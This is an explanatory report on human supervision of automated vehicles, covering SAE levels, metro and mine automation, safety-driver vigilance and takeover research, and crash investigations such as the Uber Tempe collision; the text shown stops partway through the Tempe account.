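# Human supervision of automated vehicles: shuttles and buses compared with robotaxis, trucks and trains

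## What does "driverless" mean, and where can the supervising person be?

An automated vehicle has an automated driving system, which is hardware and software that can do all of the driving for all or part of a trip. Such vehicles now carry passengers on city streets, haul freight on highways and run as trains under many cities. People still supervise nearly all of them. Some ride on board, others sit in a control room that may be in another town, and a few wait at a depot to be sent to a vehicle that has stopped.

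In ordinary speech, "driverless" means that nobody sits at the wheel, but somebody may still be watching. "Supervised" is also ambiguous, because the supervisor may be on board or far away. As of 2026, even some buses run without staff on board, but almost every public transport service is still supervised by somebody, usually from a distance.

### The driving task and the levels

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which the engineering society SAE International wrote with the International Organization for Standardization. Its central concept is the "dynamic driving task" (here, the driving task), which covers everything a driver does from moment to moment to operate a vehicle in traffic: steering, accelerating and braking, watching the surroundings and responding to them, planning manoeuvres such as lane changes,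 and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn and signals. It doesn't include choosing the destination, route or departure time, or helping a passenger with a wheelchair. A good part of a bus driver's work therefore falls outside the driving task, and even a system that automates the driving task perfectly leaves that work undone.

The standard sorts automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, by how the person and the system divide this task. At Level 0 the person does everything, and at Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed. The differences that matter for supervision are between Levels 2, 3 and 4.

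A Level 2 feature steers and controls speed at the same time, but it cannot recognise or handle some events on the road. The person has to watch continuously and is still the driver, even with their hands off the wheel. In SAE International's interview *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for the levels, gave General Motors' Super Cruise as an example and said its driver must be ready to take over with or without a warning.

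At Level 3, the system performs the whole driving task, including watching the road, and the person may look away. That person must still be able to take over when the system signals, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the signal. At Level 4, nobody has to respond to such a signal. If something breaks, or the vehicle reaches the limits of the conditions it can handle, the system stops the vehicle safely by itself. Everyone inside is a passenger, including anyone in the driver's seat. Level 5, which no vehicle in service has reached, would extend this ability to any road and any conditions that an ordinary human driver can manage.

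An automation level describes what the manufacturer designed the system to do, not who is present. SAE International classes a Level 4 prototype as Level 4 even while a test driver watches from inside and brakes when necessary. A Level 3 vehicle can run with nobody on board if the person who must take over is at a remote location. Whether the driver's seat is occupied is therefore poor evidence of a vehicle's level. An outsider can't determine the level by testing either, because the manufacturer assigns it and no complete test exists.

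The standard's definition of "driverless operation" also differs from everyday usage. It covers a vehicle with an automated driving system that is either empty or carries only people who are neither driving nor standing ready to drive. A bus with an attendant who only looks after passengers is driverless by this definition, though most of those passengers would call it staffed. The standard reserves "supervise" for a driver who watches a Level 1 or Level 2 feature and immediately corrects its mistakes, so nobody supervises a Level 4 vehicle in this sense. Lawmakers and operators use the word more broadly, for anyone whose job is to watch over a vehicle or help it. Only the broader sense allows a comparison between a bus with a safety driver and a robotaxi with a control room.

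### The operating domain, fallback and the minimal risk condition

A level means little without the operating domain (engineers say "operational design domain"), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and times of day the system's makers designed it for. One of the standard's examples is a truck that carries parts from a particular sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away, by day and along a prescribed route. Another vehicle might drive only within a military base, in daylight and at no more than 25 miles per hour.

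Airport people movers show how much the domain matters. They have run without drivers for decades, and SAE International counts them as Level 4, but they follow a fixed course behind barriers that keep everything else out. Driving at Level 3 on an open road, in mixed traffic and rain, is a much harder technical problem, even though the level is lower. A company that wants its vehicles to need less human help can therefore improve the system or choose an easier place to run it. A manufacturer may also restrict the domain for non-technical reasons, either because the revenue is in one district or because it does not want the risk of operating in another.

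Fallback is the response when the system fails or the vehicle is about to leave its domain. At Level 3, a person performs it by continuing to drive or by stopping somewhere safe. At Level 4, the system performs it by bringing the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that lowers the chance of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. In the standard example, the vehicle turns on its hazard lights, pulls onto the shoulder, parks and calls for help, but the definition also allows it to simply stop in its lane.

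That latitude is a weakness. An essay by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) compares two breakdowns. In the first, a driveshaft snaps in heavy traffic and the vehicle stops where it is, which is the best any driver could have done. In the second, a collision with a deer disables the sensors. The vehicle could still roll to the shoulder, but it stops in the lane because the system can no longer detect whether the way is clear. Under the standard's wording, both vehicles have reached a minimal risk condition. The essay proposes distinguishing the condition one should expect, given the road and the vehicle's mechanical state, from the condition the system can actually reach, and counting the deer case as a system failure. Otherwise, any system that can stop a vehicle would qualify as Level 4, and there would be no Level 3 systems.

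The objection seems right. A bus standing in a live lane with its lights flashing may satisfy the definition, but in practice somebody still has to move it out of the lane. Level 4 removes the need for a person who can react within seconds, but someone must still deal with the problems that remain after the vehicle stops.

In a more severe failure, the system loses all power or computing capacity and cannot perform any fallback. Some vehicles have a separate function that then brakes them to a stop in their path. The standard calls this a failure mitigation strategy and does not count it as reaching a minimal risk condition. Some of these terms differ in newer texts. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft proposal to amend WP.29/2026/137 (UNR)* (2026), a proposed change to the draft UN regulation on automated driving, replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with fallback to a "mitigated risk condition".

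### Where the person can be

The supervising person can be in one of six positions, from the driver's seat outwards. In general, only someone who already has a hand on the controls can prevent a collision in the last second.

The closest a supervising person can be is at the wheel, as a safety driver. SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020) calls this person an "in-vehicle fallback test driver". A safety driver can immediately steer, brake or accelerate to prevent a crash that the system is about to cause, but not if he or she is bored and misses the hazard, or if the hazard leaves no time to react.

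Many shuttles have no steering wheel, and the staff member on board has only an emergency stop. It can prevent a collision when braking is enough, but not when the shuttle needs to swerve or get out of the way of a truck reversing towards it. A sudden stop can also throw a standing passenger to the floor. In vehicles without driver controls, passengers may have a stop lever too; the staff member's advantage over them is training and attention. SAE International notes that the vehicle may respond to the lever by pulling over or by stopping in its path.

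Some shuttles also carry a handheld controller that the person on board can use to steer round an obstacle. SAE calls that person a "remote driver", even inside the vehicle, because they are not using a driver's seat and its controls. BSI (2023), the British standards body, uses "remote" only for people who are out of sight of the vehicle, which is closer to what most readers would expect.

An attendant is on board for the passengers and has no part in the driving, so cannot prevent harm on the road. Attendants can prevent a good deal of harm inside the vehicle, such as falls, fights, or a frightened crowd forcing the doors after an unexplained stop.

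The next position is a control room, where a person watches the vehicle's cameras and technical state. Remote monitoring does not influence the vehicle's motion. The observer may notice smoke, a passenger on the floor or a bus that has stood too long in one place, but must take a separate action to respond. In *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) do not treat monitoring as a separate form of remote operation, because an observer needs to know what to look for and what to do about it. They also describe an intermediate power, which other researchers call remote intervention, that lets a remote person order a safe stop or release a waiting vehicle without steering it.

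A person in the control room may instead answer the vehicle's requests. If the person supplies information or permission and the vehicle keeps driving itself, this is remote assistance. If the person steers, brakes or accelerates, it is remote driving. Shi and colleagues distinguish the two by where the human input enters the vehicle's processing. Input that helps the system perceive or plan is assistance, and input that goes straight to the controllers, steering or brakes is driving. The operator's equipment therefore does not determine which it is. An operator could turn a steering wheel at a desk and still be giving assistance if the vehicle used the movement only as a hint that the dark patch ahead is a shadow and not an obstacle.

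Remote assistance mainly prevents vehicles from getting stuck. AVSC (2023), an industry safety consortium, recommends that a vehicle facing a situation beyond its abilities bring itself to a minimal risk condition, after which it can ask for guidance. The vehicle remains responsible for safety throughout, as the safety researcher Philip Koopman stresses in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*. On this view, frequent calls for help are expensive but not dangerous. The danger is a vehicle that should call but doesn't because it is "driving confused without realizing it", and a person who waits for requests cannot prevent that. Assistants can also introduce risk. If one tells the system to disregard a detected object, the vehicle may end up outside its operating domain, where it no longer avoids collisions reliably, and Shi and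 colleagues conclude that the assistant must then watch it continuously.

The technician on call in the field is farthest away and can't affect what happens in the first minutes. But when the data connection has failed or a wheel has come off, nobody in a control room can move the vehicle. How long it blocks the street and how long its passengers sit inside then depend on how soon the technician arrives.

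### The vehicles

The positions suit some vehicles better than others. An automated shuttle is small and usually slow, keeps to a fixed route or a small area, and often lacks a driver's seat. A full-size bus travels with ordinary traffic, and some of its passengers stand. A robotaxi is an automated car that picks people up on demand within a service area, and its passengers sit and can wear seat belts. A driverless highway truck carries nobody, but its weight and speed make stopping in a live lane a serious hazard. A low-speed delivery vehicle also carries only goods, and it can do less harm. An automated train cannot steer, and on many lines it has the track to itself. SAE International excludes vehicles that run only on rails from its levels, and railways have their own scale. At the highest grade, Grade of Automation 4, a train needs no staff on board.

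### A van in the lane

Suppose an automated bus comes up behind a parked van on a two-lane street. To pass, the bus would have to cross a double line into the oncoming lane, which its system will not do without human help. The bus stops and stays there, though nobody is in danger yet.

| Where the person is | What happens next |
|---|---|
| At the wheel | The safety driver takes over, checks for oncoming traffic and drives round the van. |
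| On board with an emergency stop | The button is useless, since the bus has already stopped. The person waits for the van to leave or phones the control room. |
| On board as an attendant | The attendant explains the delay and perhaps gets off to look for the van's driver. Somebody else has to move the bus. |
| In a control room, watching | The observer sees that the bus is stationary, but has to call someone or take on another role to change that. |
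| In a control room, answering requests | A remote assistant approves a path across the line, and the bus drives it by itself. Or a remote driver steers the bus past. |
| On call in the field | A technician travels to the bus and drives it round the van, unless the van has left by then. |

A more capable bus, with such manoeuvres inside its operating domain, would check the oncoming lane and go round without asking anyone.

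Wendling used almost the same case in the interview with SAE International to separate the levels. She said the vehicle is Level 3 if a remote person drives it past the obstacle, and Level 4 if the person sends instructions and the vehicle carries them out. The standard itself is less strict. It allows a human to temporarily operate a vehicle built to run without a driver, and one of its examples is a Level 4 delivery vehicle that parks itself after a failure, after which a remote driver brings it back to its yard. The more sensible test is whether the bus needed the person's help to stay safe. It had already stopped safely behind the van and needed help only to continue.

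## Why were metros, mines and ports automated first?

Vehicles in metro tunnels, opencast mines and container terminals lost their drivers long before buses on ordinary streets did, because the owners of these sites decide what comes in. Anybody may use a street, so a bus has to cope with obstacles such as vans parked in its lane. Kobe in Japan opened the first metro line with no staff on its trains in 1981. Driverless vehicles began carrying containers around a Rotterdam terminal in 1993, and mining companies put driverless haul trucks into regular service from about 2008. None of these vehicles could have crossed a town, but their surroundings were simple enough that they didn't need to.

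### The grades of train automation

Railways measure automation by the jobs that staff still do. The *World Report on Metro Automation 2018* (2020), from the International Association of Public Transport (UITP), sorts trains into four grades according to who does each of four jobs.

| Grade | Starting the train | Stopping it | Closing the doors | Dealing with disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Driver |
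| 2 | Automatic | Automatic | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Automatic | Automatic | Attendant | Attendant |
| 4 | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |

At Grade 1 a driver controls the train, but a safety system called automatic train protection brakes if the train goes too fast or passes the point where it must stop. Grade 2 adds automatic train operation, which drives the train from one station to the next while the driver sits in the cab, closes the doors and watches the track. London's Victoria line works this way. At Grade 3 nobody has to sit at the front, but an attendant on board closes the doors and takes over when something goes wrong. A Grade 4 train needs nobody on board and has no driver's cab.

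The rail grades cover work outside the driving task, such as closing the doors and dealing with breakdowns, while SAE's levels for road vehicles do not. A bus whose attendant still did this work could reach Level 4 but would be at about Grade 3 on the rail scale.

The last cell of the table makes Grade 4 trains look less dependent on staff than they are. When one breaks down, someone often has to walk to it and drive it by hand. A grade also describes how designers intended the line to run, and operators may still staff the trains. Hong Kong's South Island line can run at Grade 4, but an attendant rides on every train.

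### How a train runs with nobody on board

A metro train travelling at 80 km/h and braking at one metre per second squared needs about 250 metres to stop. In a curved tunnel no camera can see that far, so a driverless train may not detect an obstacle in time. It therefore depends on information from the line about where every other train is, and on barriers that keep everything else off the track.

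Siemens' *Rail automation in mass transit systems* (2013) describes how rail automation controls trains. Each train continuously measures how far it has travelled and exchanges data by radio with a trackside computer. That computer tracks all the trains in its section and calculates each one's movement authority, which is how far it may go. Interlockings, the equipment that prevents conflicting routes, protect the line ahead. On board, automatic train operation controls the speed, and a separate system, automatic train protection, checks the speed and overrides it by braking if necessary.

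Older signalling divides the line into fixed blocks and lets a train enter a block only when the train ahead has left it. Many automated metros use a moving block instead. Computers continuously recalculate the minimum gap between two trains, which is the braking distance at the current speed plus a safety margin. Since braking distance grows with the square of speed, the train in the example needs only about 60 metres to stop from 40 km/h. Slow trains can therefore run closer together without waiting at the edge of a block.

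The weak point is the platform, where hundreds of people stand beside the track. Most automated lines close it off with platform doors. In 2018, UITP found these doors at 77% of stations on automated lines and at 87% of the stations built in the preceding decade. Other stations use sensors that raise an alarm when a person or a large object falls onto the track. An approaching train then brakes at once or, if it is far enough away, stops at the start of the next platform. Trains at neighbouring stations stay where they are.

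The Copenhagen metro first tried the sensors at its above-ground stations. Cox (2014), its operations manager, explains in *Copenhagen Metro* that it decided to replace them with platform gates at 12 stations because the sensors raised so many false alarms. Gates remove the need to distinguish a person from a harmless disturbance because they keep both out.

Staff in a control room handle most of the remaining tasks. They can see inside the trains and speak to passengers over an intercom. If a smoke detector goes off, the train normally continues to the next station, where staff can investigate. If it stops in a tunnel, its doors stay locked until control room staff have halted oncoming trains and cut the power to the conductor rail. These staff do not drive the trains, so in the terms used for road vehicles, their work is remote monitoring with some power to intervene.

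### How much of the world's metro is driverless?

UITP's *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025) lists 2,279 km of Grade 4 metro in 60 urban areas at the end of 2023. That was 11% of the world's metro length and 14% of its lines, or roughly 115 lines. *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro*, from the Paris operator's international arm, RATP Dev, gives a newer figure of more than 2,300 km, about 1,000 km of it in China. The true total must be well above 2,300 km, because Riyadh alone has since opened six automated lines totalling 176 km.

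RATP Dev also cites a projection that the network will double by 2030. In 2018 UITP counted 1,026 km and expected the length to triple by 2023, but it only slightly more than doubled.

Nearly all the growth in automated metros comes from new lines. Nuremberg finished converting a line in 2009 and Paris converted its Line 1 in 2012, but UITP expected conversions to supply less than 7% of the growth in the following decade. Even a railway with its own tunnel is much easier to automate if its builders planned for it, because engineers converting an old line have to install the new system while the trains keep running.

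### Docklands and Copenhagen

London's Docklands Light Railway has run without drivers in cabs since 1987, but each train still has a member of staff on board. TfL's *More accessible journeys for DLR customers as a new pre-booked assistance trial* describes a network of 45 stations and 38 km of track with no dedicated station staff, so the attendant, officially a passenger service agent, is often the only employee a passenger can find. Unlike an attendant on a road shuttle, a Docklands attendant is also a reserve driver. One told FitzGerald (2019), in *Things you only know if you're a DLR operator*, that the agents drive trains to and from the depot and, after a breakdown, operate them by hand using controls hidden at the front.

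Copenhagen's metro trains carry no permanent staff, but in 2014, when the metro had 34 trains and 22 stations, Cox counted about 90 stewards, a similar number of technicians and about 30 control-room staff. Each steward patrolled about three stations, checking tickets and helping passengers, and had to be able to reach an incident in under ten minutes. The control room had at least five people on duty at peak times, or one for about every seven trains in the fleet.

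The system has grown since then, but the division of work is much the same. The operator, Metro Service, says its stewards can still drive a train manually if needed. According to its *Working in the Control Room*, traffic controllers, supervisors and people who only inform passengers staff the control room round the clock. A simple ratio of trains to staff therefore overstates how many people are controlling traffic.

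The London and Copenhagen railways both employ staff who can drive a failed train. In London one is already on board, while in Copenhagen passengers may have to wait some minutes for one to arrive. But Copenhagen can add trains when demand rises without finding a driver for each one, and staff who aren't assigned to a particular train can spend more time with passengers.

The Copenhagen metro also had stewards on its trains when it opened in 2002. The operator put them there so that passengers could trust somebody to deal with failures quickly, and it hired extra guides to look after customers. It moved to the present arrangement as the trains became more reliable.

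### People movers and roads of their own

Airports had driverless trains before cities did. Tampa's airport opened its first people mover in 1971, and Seattle's followed in 1973. People movers are small trains or cabins that run on a guideway, usually over a short distance between terminals. The guideway steers them, which leaves the automation to control speed, stops and doors. The airport also owns everything the vehicle passes.

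The ParkShuttle near Rotterdam applied the same idea to a vehicle on tyres. Since 1999 small driverless buses have linked the Kralingse Zoom metro station with the Rivium business park. They run in their own lane and find their position from magnets in the road surface. The lane keeps them away from oncoming cars, parked vans and cyclists, so they avoid the hardest part of city driving, which is predicting what other people will do. They can follow a stored path and stop for anything in front of them.

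Where the separate lane crosses an ordinary road, barriers and signals stop the other traffic, much as they do at a railway level crossing. This method doesn't work along a whole street, so a plan to extend the ParkShuttle over a public road towards a ferry stop raised a different problem. On such a stretch the vehicle has to recognise cars and cyclists and give way to them. The magnets can't detect either, and the vehicle's own limited abilities had not been apparent while it ran in a separate lane.

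### Haul trucks

Mines restrict driverless trucks to a marked zone and control who enters it, because they cannot build guideways along roads that move as the pit grows. Anyone who wants to enter needs training and permission. Graders, water carts and pickups with human drivers carry satellite positioning and a radio so that the site's control system can track them. The system assigns each driverless truck a route and a stretch of road, and it slows or stops the truck if another vehicle's predicted path comes too close. People may walk in the active zone only after a controller has closed off that area. The trucks also carry radar or laser sensors to detect rocks and anything else that has no transmitter.

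The controllers may be at the mine or in a city far away. They assign work, change the digital map and deal with trucks that have stopped, often by sending a colleague in a pickup to look. The number of trucks one controller can manage depends mainly on how often the trucks need help.

The weakness of the arrangement is that people and machines must share the same plan. In Western Australia in 2014, a driverless truck following its assigned route turned across the path of a water cart, whose driver didn't know it was about to turn. The truck detected the cart and braked too late, and the two collided. The collision was mostly due to how the mine planned routes and told drivers about them, though better sensors might have softened the impact.

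Autonomous mining fleets have grown quickly. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counted 5,684 trucks at surface mines in July 2026, including 3,843 in China. A year earlier, the trade publication Mining Technology used the same company's data to report 3,832 worldwide and 2,090 in China, and expected a total close to 5,000 by the end of 2030, which the count passed within twelve months.

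Outside China, the number of trucks rose only about 6%, from 1,742 to 1,841. Part of the Chinese rise may come from better counting, since GlobalData's head of mining research spoke to Mining Technology of the number "identified" there. The 2026 total also includes "autonomous-ready" trucks, which have the equipment but may still have a driver. Even so, the larger Chinese sites are no longer trials. The Baishihu coal mine had 420 trucks in 2025. The manufacturer EACON says it has delivered more than 3,000 worldwide, according to the trade publication Skillings.

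### Container terminals

Automated container terminals separate people from vehicles more strictly than mines do. Driverless carriers travel between the quay and the storage stacks over a paved area that pedestrians may not enter. The carriers use markers in the pavement to determine their position, and the terminal's software stores every container's destination and assigns the routes. When a technician must reach a broken carrier, the control room closes part of the area and sends the other carriers around it.

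Ports are harder to automate on the landward side, where outside truck drivers collect containers, because the terminal has not trained these drivers as a mine trains its staff. A common solution is to keep them out of the automated area in separate bays, have them stand clear of the truck, and have a crane operator in a control room supervise the last metres of the lift.

### Which conditions matter?

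Metros, mines and port terminals have four advantages over city streets: access is controlled, the operator knows the users, stopping is safe, and the vehicles and site have the same owner. None of these holds at every site, and the exceptions show which matter most.

Many mainline railways have had fences since the nineteenth century, but nearly all their trains still have drivers. Controlled access is enough only if the operator can rely on the track being clear without anyone looking at it, and a fence along hundreds of kilometres is a weaker barrier than a tunnel wall. Animals and fallen trees get onto the track, cars use level crossings, and most platforms are open. A fast train may need more than a kilometre to stop. Hamburg began running highly automated trains on track shared with other traffic in 2021, but kept drivers on board for passenger trips.

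Even on a metro, that reliance can fail. In Taichung, Taiwan, in 2023, a crane fell from a building site onto the line while a driverless train stood at a station. The train set off and hit it. Staff had warned the control centre, but applying the emergency brakes remotely took about 20 seconds, which was too long. A driver watching the track would probably not have left the station.

Ownership explains some of the early automation that fencing does not. On a European main line, several companies run trains of different ages on track they don't own, and the signalling can locate every train only if all the companies install compatible equipment. Rio Tinto avoids this problem on its iron ore railway in Western Australia, where trains have run without drivers since 2018. The line is long, open to the weather and crossed by roads, but one company runs the mines, the trains and the port, so it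 can recover the cost of equipment in one part of the business through savings in another.

A single owner may still prefer to keep staff on its vehicles. Docklands has separate tracks and one transport authority, and UITP listed it in 2018 among the networks with confirmed plans for full automation, yet attendants remain on the trains. Most mines also control access to their sites, but autonomous, autonomous-ready and remotely operated machines make up only 4.2% of the main types of mining equipment, according to an estimate reported by Mining Technology. Owners need a reason to spend money on automation. Remote mines that pay high wages and run trucks day and night have a strong one. Metros often automate to run trains more frequently, because short trains every two minutes would otherwise need many drivers.

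Metros can be automated without the operator knowing anything about the passengers, some of whom are drunk or are young children, because platform doors keep them away from moving trains. Haul roads in mines have no such doors, so the mine operator has to know who is there and what training they have had. The water cart collision suggests that this is less reliable than physical separation. A truck on a public highway can't count on other road users being either known to its operator or kept out of its way.

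Stopping keeps a train from hitting anything only if the train can stop in time, so it is not always a safe response. In late 2025 a new Docklands train overran its stopping point on slippery rails. TfL's *New DLR trains returning to customer service by late summer* describes later changes to the braking software. The new fleet stayed out of service for ten months, according to Eastern Eye's *London's newest DLR trains were pulled over a braking fault*.

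Another risk is that passengers may leave a train that has stopped in a tunnel. France has averaged 40 evacuations between stations a year over the past decade, and the number is rising, according to the national safety agency STRMTG's *Étude sur les évacuations des métros automatiques* (2025). Some of the largest involved several thousand people, though these included evacuations on the RER A, a suburban line whose trains have drivers. The agency notes that automatic control systems frequently stop trains in tunnels as a precaution. In its scenario, if a passenger pulls the evacuation handle after a train has fully left the station and stopped, an evacuation begins that nobody can reverse.

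When passengers evacuate one train, the system cuts the power and stops every train in the zone, and passengers on those trains may then decide to leave as well. In *Gestion de l'évacuation passagers*, Siemens engineers Kircher and Vaucher De La Croix (2025) propose waiting a few minutes to release the doors after somebody pulls the handle. During that time, control room staff could look at the cameras, talk to the passengers and decide whether they need to get out. A fire alarm or the loss of the radio link would end the delay at once.

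The proposal assumes that a calm voice can keep people where they are for a few minutes, which seems plausible if help is on its way. Copenhagen's ten-minute target for its stewards therefore helps make a stop safe. A stopped mine truck has nobody inside, so its owner can leave it there until somebody is free.

A person who takes over a failed automated train can also cause an accident. In Kuala Lumpur in 2021, both control computers on a metro train failed, and a driver came to drive it manually to the depot. The driver set off in the wrong direction and hit another train, injuring 213 people. Automatic protection did not intervene because the failed train had disappeared from the system.

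## What does a safety driver on board do, and how well does it work?

When an automated metro train fails, it usually stops before a member of staff drives it. On a street, a safety driver may have to take control of a moving vehicle within a second or two, without warning from the system. The driver has usually been watching for hours with nothing happening, which makes a good response less likely.

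### The job

A safety driver has to follow the traffic as any driver does and also predict what the vehicle will do, because someone who waits until it has clearly made a mistake may have no room left to correct it. Some vehicles have a button for taking control, in addition to the pedals and steering wheel. Schneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2026), in *User Experience in Human-Machine Interaction*, used one such vehicle, a modified Audi, for trials in Germany, where the law required a safety driver.

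Test drivers also log faults. Uber's drivers used a tablet to record odd behaviour by the system, and they were supposed to keep their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake. These duties conflicted because using the tablet meant looking away from the road, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

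On a shuttle, the safety driver also looks after the passengers and may help somebody up a ramp. In Las Vegas, the person on board received passengers, started the automated driving, opened and closed the doors and reported faults to a control centre in France. He also used a handheld controller to load the shuttle onto a tow truck, according to the NTSB's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle*. Operators often call this person an attendant, even when the job includes braking and driving.

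### Six bus drivers in Oxfordshire

MultiCAV, a British trial, put an automated minibus into passenger service in 2023. For five weeks it circled the Milton Park business park at up to 20 mph (32 km/h). Later it ran for seven weeks between the park and Didcot Parkway station, a 10 km round trip with a stretch at 40 mph. Flower, Calvert and Parkhurst interviewed all six safety drivers and their trainer for *Experiences of the Safety Operator Role in the MultiCAV Project* (2024).

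First Bus advertised the job on a depot noticeboard. It chose people by their driving experience, their collisions in the past five years and the complaints against them, and it wanted them to have a positive attitude to the trial. The six drivers it chose had driven buses for 4 to 16 years. Their extra training took less than two days: a few hours on an old airfield, a morning in a classroom and four hours on the route, with all six sharing the time at the wheel. They took no formal test. Uber's training lasted at least three weeks and included written and driving tests, but its recruits needed only one to three years of driving experience.

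The trainer told the drivers to take back control whenever they were in doubt, and at first they did so "for every small reason". The bus frightened one driver by accelerating so fast to 20 mph. Others disliked how close it came to the kerb, or how wide it went on left turns. They gradually learned how the bus behaved, and by the end of the first service one of them would let it drift until it began to cross the white line. Three drivers said they still took control two to four times on each 12-minute lap, not counting the places where they always had to.

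On the second service, the drivers intervened less for safety and more for comfort or to avoid holding up traffic. One driver often took control before an old power station entrance because the bus braked harshly there.

None of the six drivers reported boredom or trouble concentrating. The project shortened their turns at the wheel from two hours to one because the work was intense, but within four days they asked for two hours again. This is encouraging, but Flower and colleagues had only the drivers' own accounts, with no eye tracking or takeover times, and the drivers were keen to join the next stage. They also paused after each lap and usually had a colleague on board. The bus needed correcting every few minutes, which kept them busy, and one that needed less correction would have been a harder test of their attention.

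### Why watching is hard

Psychologists call the ability to keep watching for a rare signal "vigilance". Laboratory work on it goes back to Norman Mackworth's studies of 1948, in which people became less likely to detect brief signals the longer they watched. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) describes two ways this can happen. Watchers may become worse at telling a signal from the background, or they may want more evidence before they respond. A safety driver who has seen the same wobble end harmlessly many times could therefore be wide awake and still brake late. The Oxfordshire driver who waited for the white line had good reason to trust the bus, but that habit would delay the driver's response if the bus one day failed to correct itself.

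Drivers in studies of automated driving also detected fewer critical events as time passed. The review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites these studies in response to some critics who think the decline is mostly a product of dull laboratory tasks. The effect is not always large. *Mind the road* compared manual with partly automated driving in a simulator and found no overall difference in how fast people responded to hazards. Responses did slow slightly over time under automation, while they stayed fairly stable in manual driving.

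Giving safety drivers more to do won't necessarily keep them attentive. In *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, participants tracked a target in a driving-based task while responding to signals for about 12 minutes. The results support the idea that attention can decline when a task demands too much as well as when it demands too little. A safety driver who uses a tablet in heavy traffic and then sits through an empty stretch of road could face both problems.

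The reliability of the automation probably affects a safety driver's attention more than the length of the shift does. People check a system less when it rarely fails, so improving the system makes its remaining failures harder for a human to catch. The NTSB cites evidence of this effect, called automation complacency, from air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship.

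Driving skill also fades without use. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes away routine practice and leaves people the difficult cases. The Oxfordshire drivers largely avoided this problem because they usually spent only two days a week on the automated bus and also drove ordinary buses. A full-time supervisor would lack that practice.

### How long a takeover takes

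Takeover time usually means the interval between the system's request and the driver's first deliberate action, such as turning the wheel by more than two degrees. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles on takeovers in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. In 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds, and company means ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. In a separate collection of 520 cases from the research literature, the average was 2.72 seconds, and study means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The manufacturers' drivers may have been faster because they were already watching the road, whereas participants in experiments often have another task. Some people need much more time than these averages.

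During a two-second takeover, a vehicle travels 11 metres at 20 km/h, 22 metres at 40 km/h and 56 metres at 100 km/h. Hard braking at 7 metres per second squared then adds about 2, 9 and 55 metres. The total stopping distance is about 13 metres for a slow shuttle and 111 metres for a vehicle on a highway. A bus with standing passengers needs a longer distance because braking that hard would throw them over. Low speed therefore protects people partly because a safety driver who responds late can still stop in time.

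Traffic density can affect takeover time more than a distraction does. In a 2016 simulator experiment by Körber and colleagues, included in the review by Liang and colleagues, young drivers with nothing else to do took over in 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. During a phone conversation, young drivers took 2.76 and 3.66 seconds. Dense traffic added about 0.9 seconds, and the conversation added less than 0.2.

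*When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern. Participants in a simulator met two hazards, a moving pedestrian and a stationary crash scene, while doing nothing else, holding a conversation or doing a memory task. The pedestrian led to longer and more variable manoeuvres than the crash scene did, and the extra tasks had smaller effects on how people controlled the car. This doesn't show that phones are harmless, because watching a video takes a driver's eyes off the road in a way that conversation doesn't.

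Unlike safety drivers, the participants in these experiments get a warning. In *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), 37 people heard and saw a message with a countdown 4, 8 or 12 seconds before the car stopped driving itself. In both *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) and *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), each participant took over nine times. The request came seven seconds before a collision, after only 30 to 60 seconds of automated driving.

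A safety driver may wait weeks for a problem and then get no request to take over, so the time needed to notice the problem adds to the reaction times measured in simulators. But safety drivers are trained and told to keep watch, while many of the simulator participants were busy with other tasks. Simulator results are therefore a poor guide to how fast a particular safety driver will react, though they do show how widely people's reaction times vary.

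### Accidents in Tempe, Las Vegas and Whitby

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a modified Volvo travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h). Its system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and with each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path.

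The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such cases, to avoid reacting to false alarms and to let the driver take over. It was also designed not to brake hard if a collision had become unavoidable. It sounded an alert about 0.2 seconds before the car hit her, too late to help.

The safety driver had been looking down for most of the six seconds before the impact. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she had looked towards where she kept it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

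The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, and full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it in time. A driver who took over in 1.14 seconds, the manufacturers' average, would have stopped in time, while one who took the 2.72 seconds typical of the research literature would have hit her, though probably at a lower speed.

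The investigators named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber's weak oversight and its failure to deal with automation complacency. The driver had completed the training, driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and won an award for her performance. Uber had cameras facing its drivers, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. They usually did so after a report of misconduct, and they often found violations. In the year before the crash, 18 drivers had broken the phone policy. A few months before the crash, Uber had also removed the second person from its test cars. That person had logged events and could have noticed both the pedestrian and the driver's phone use.

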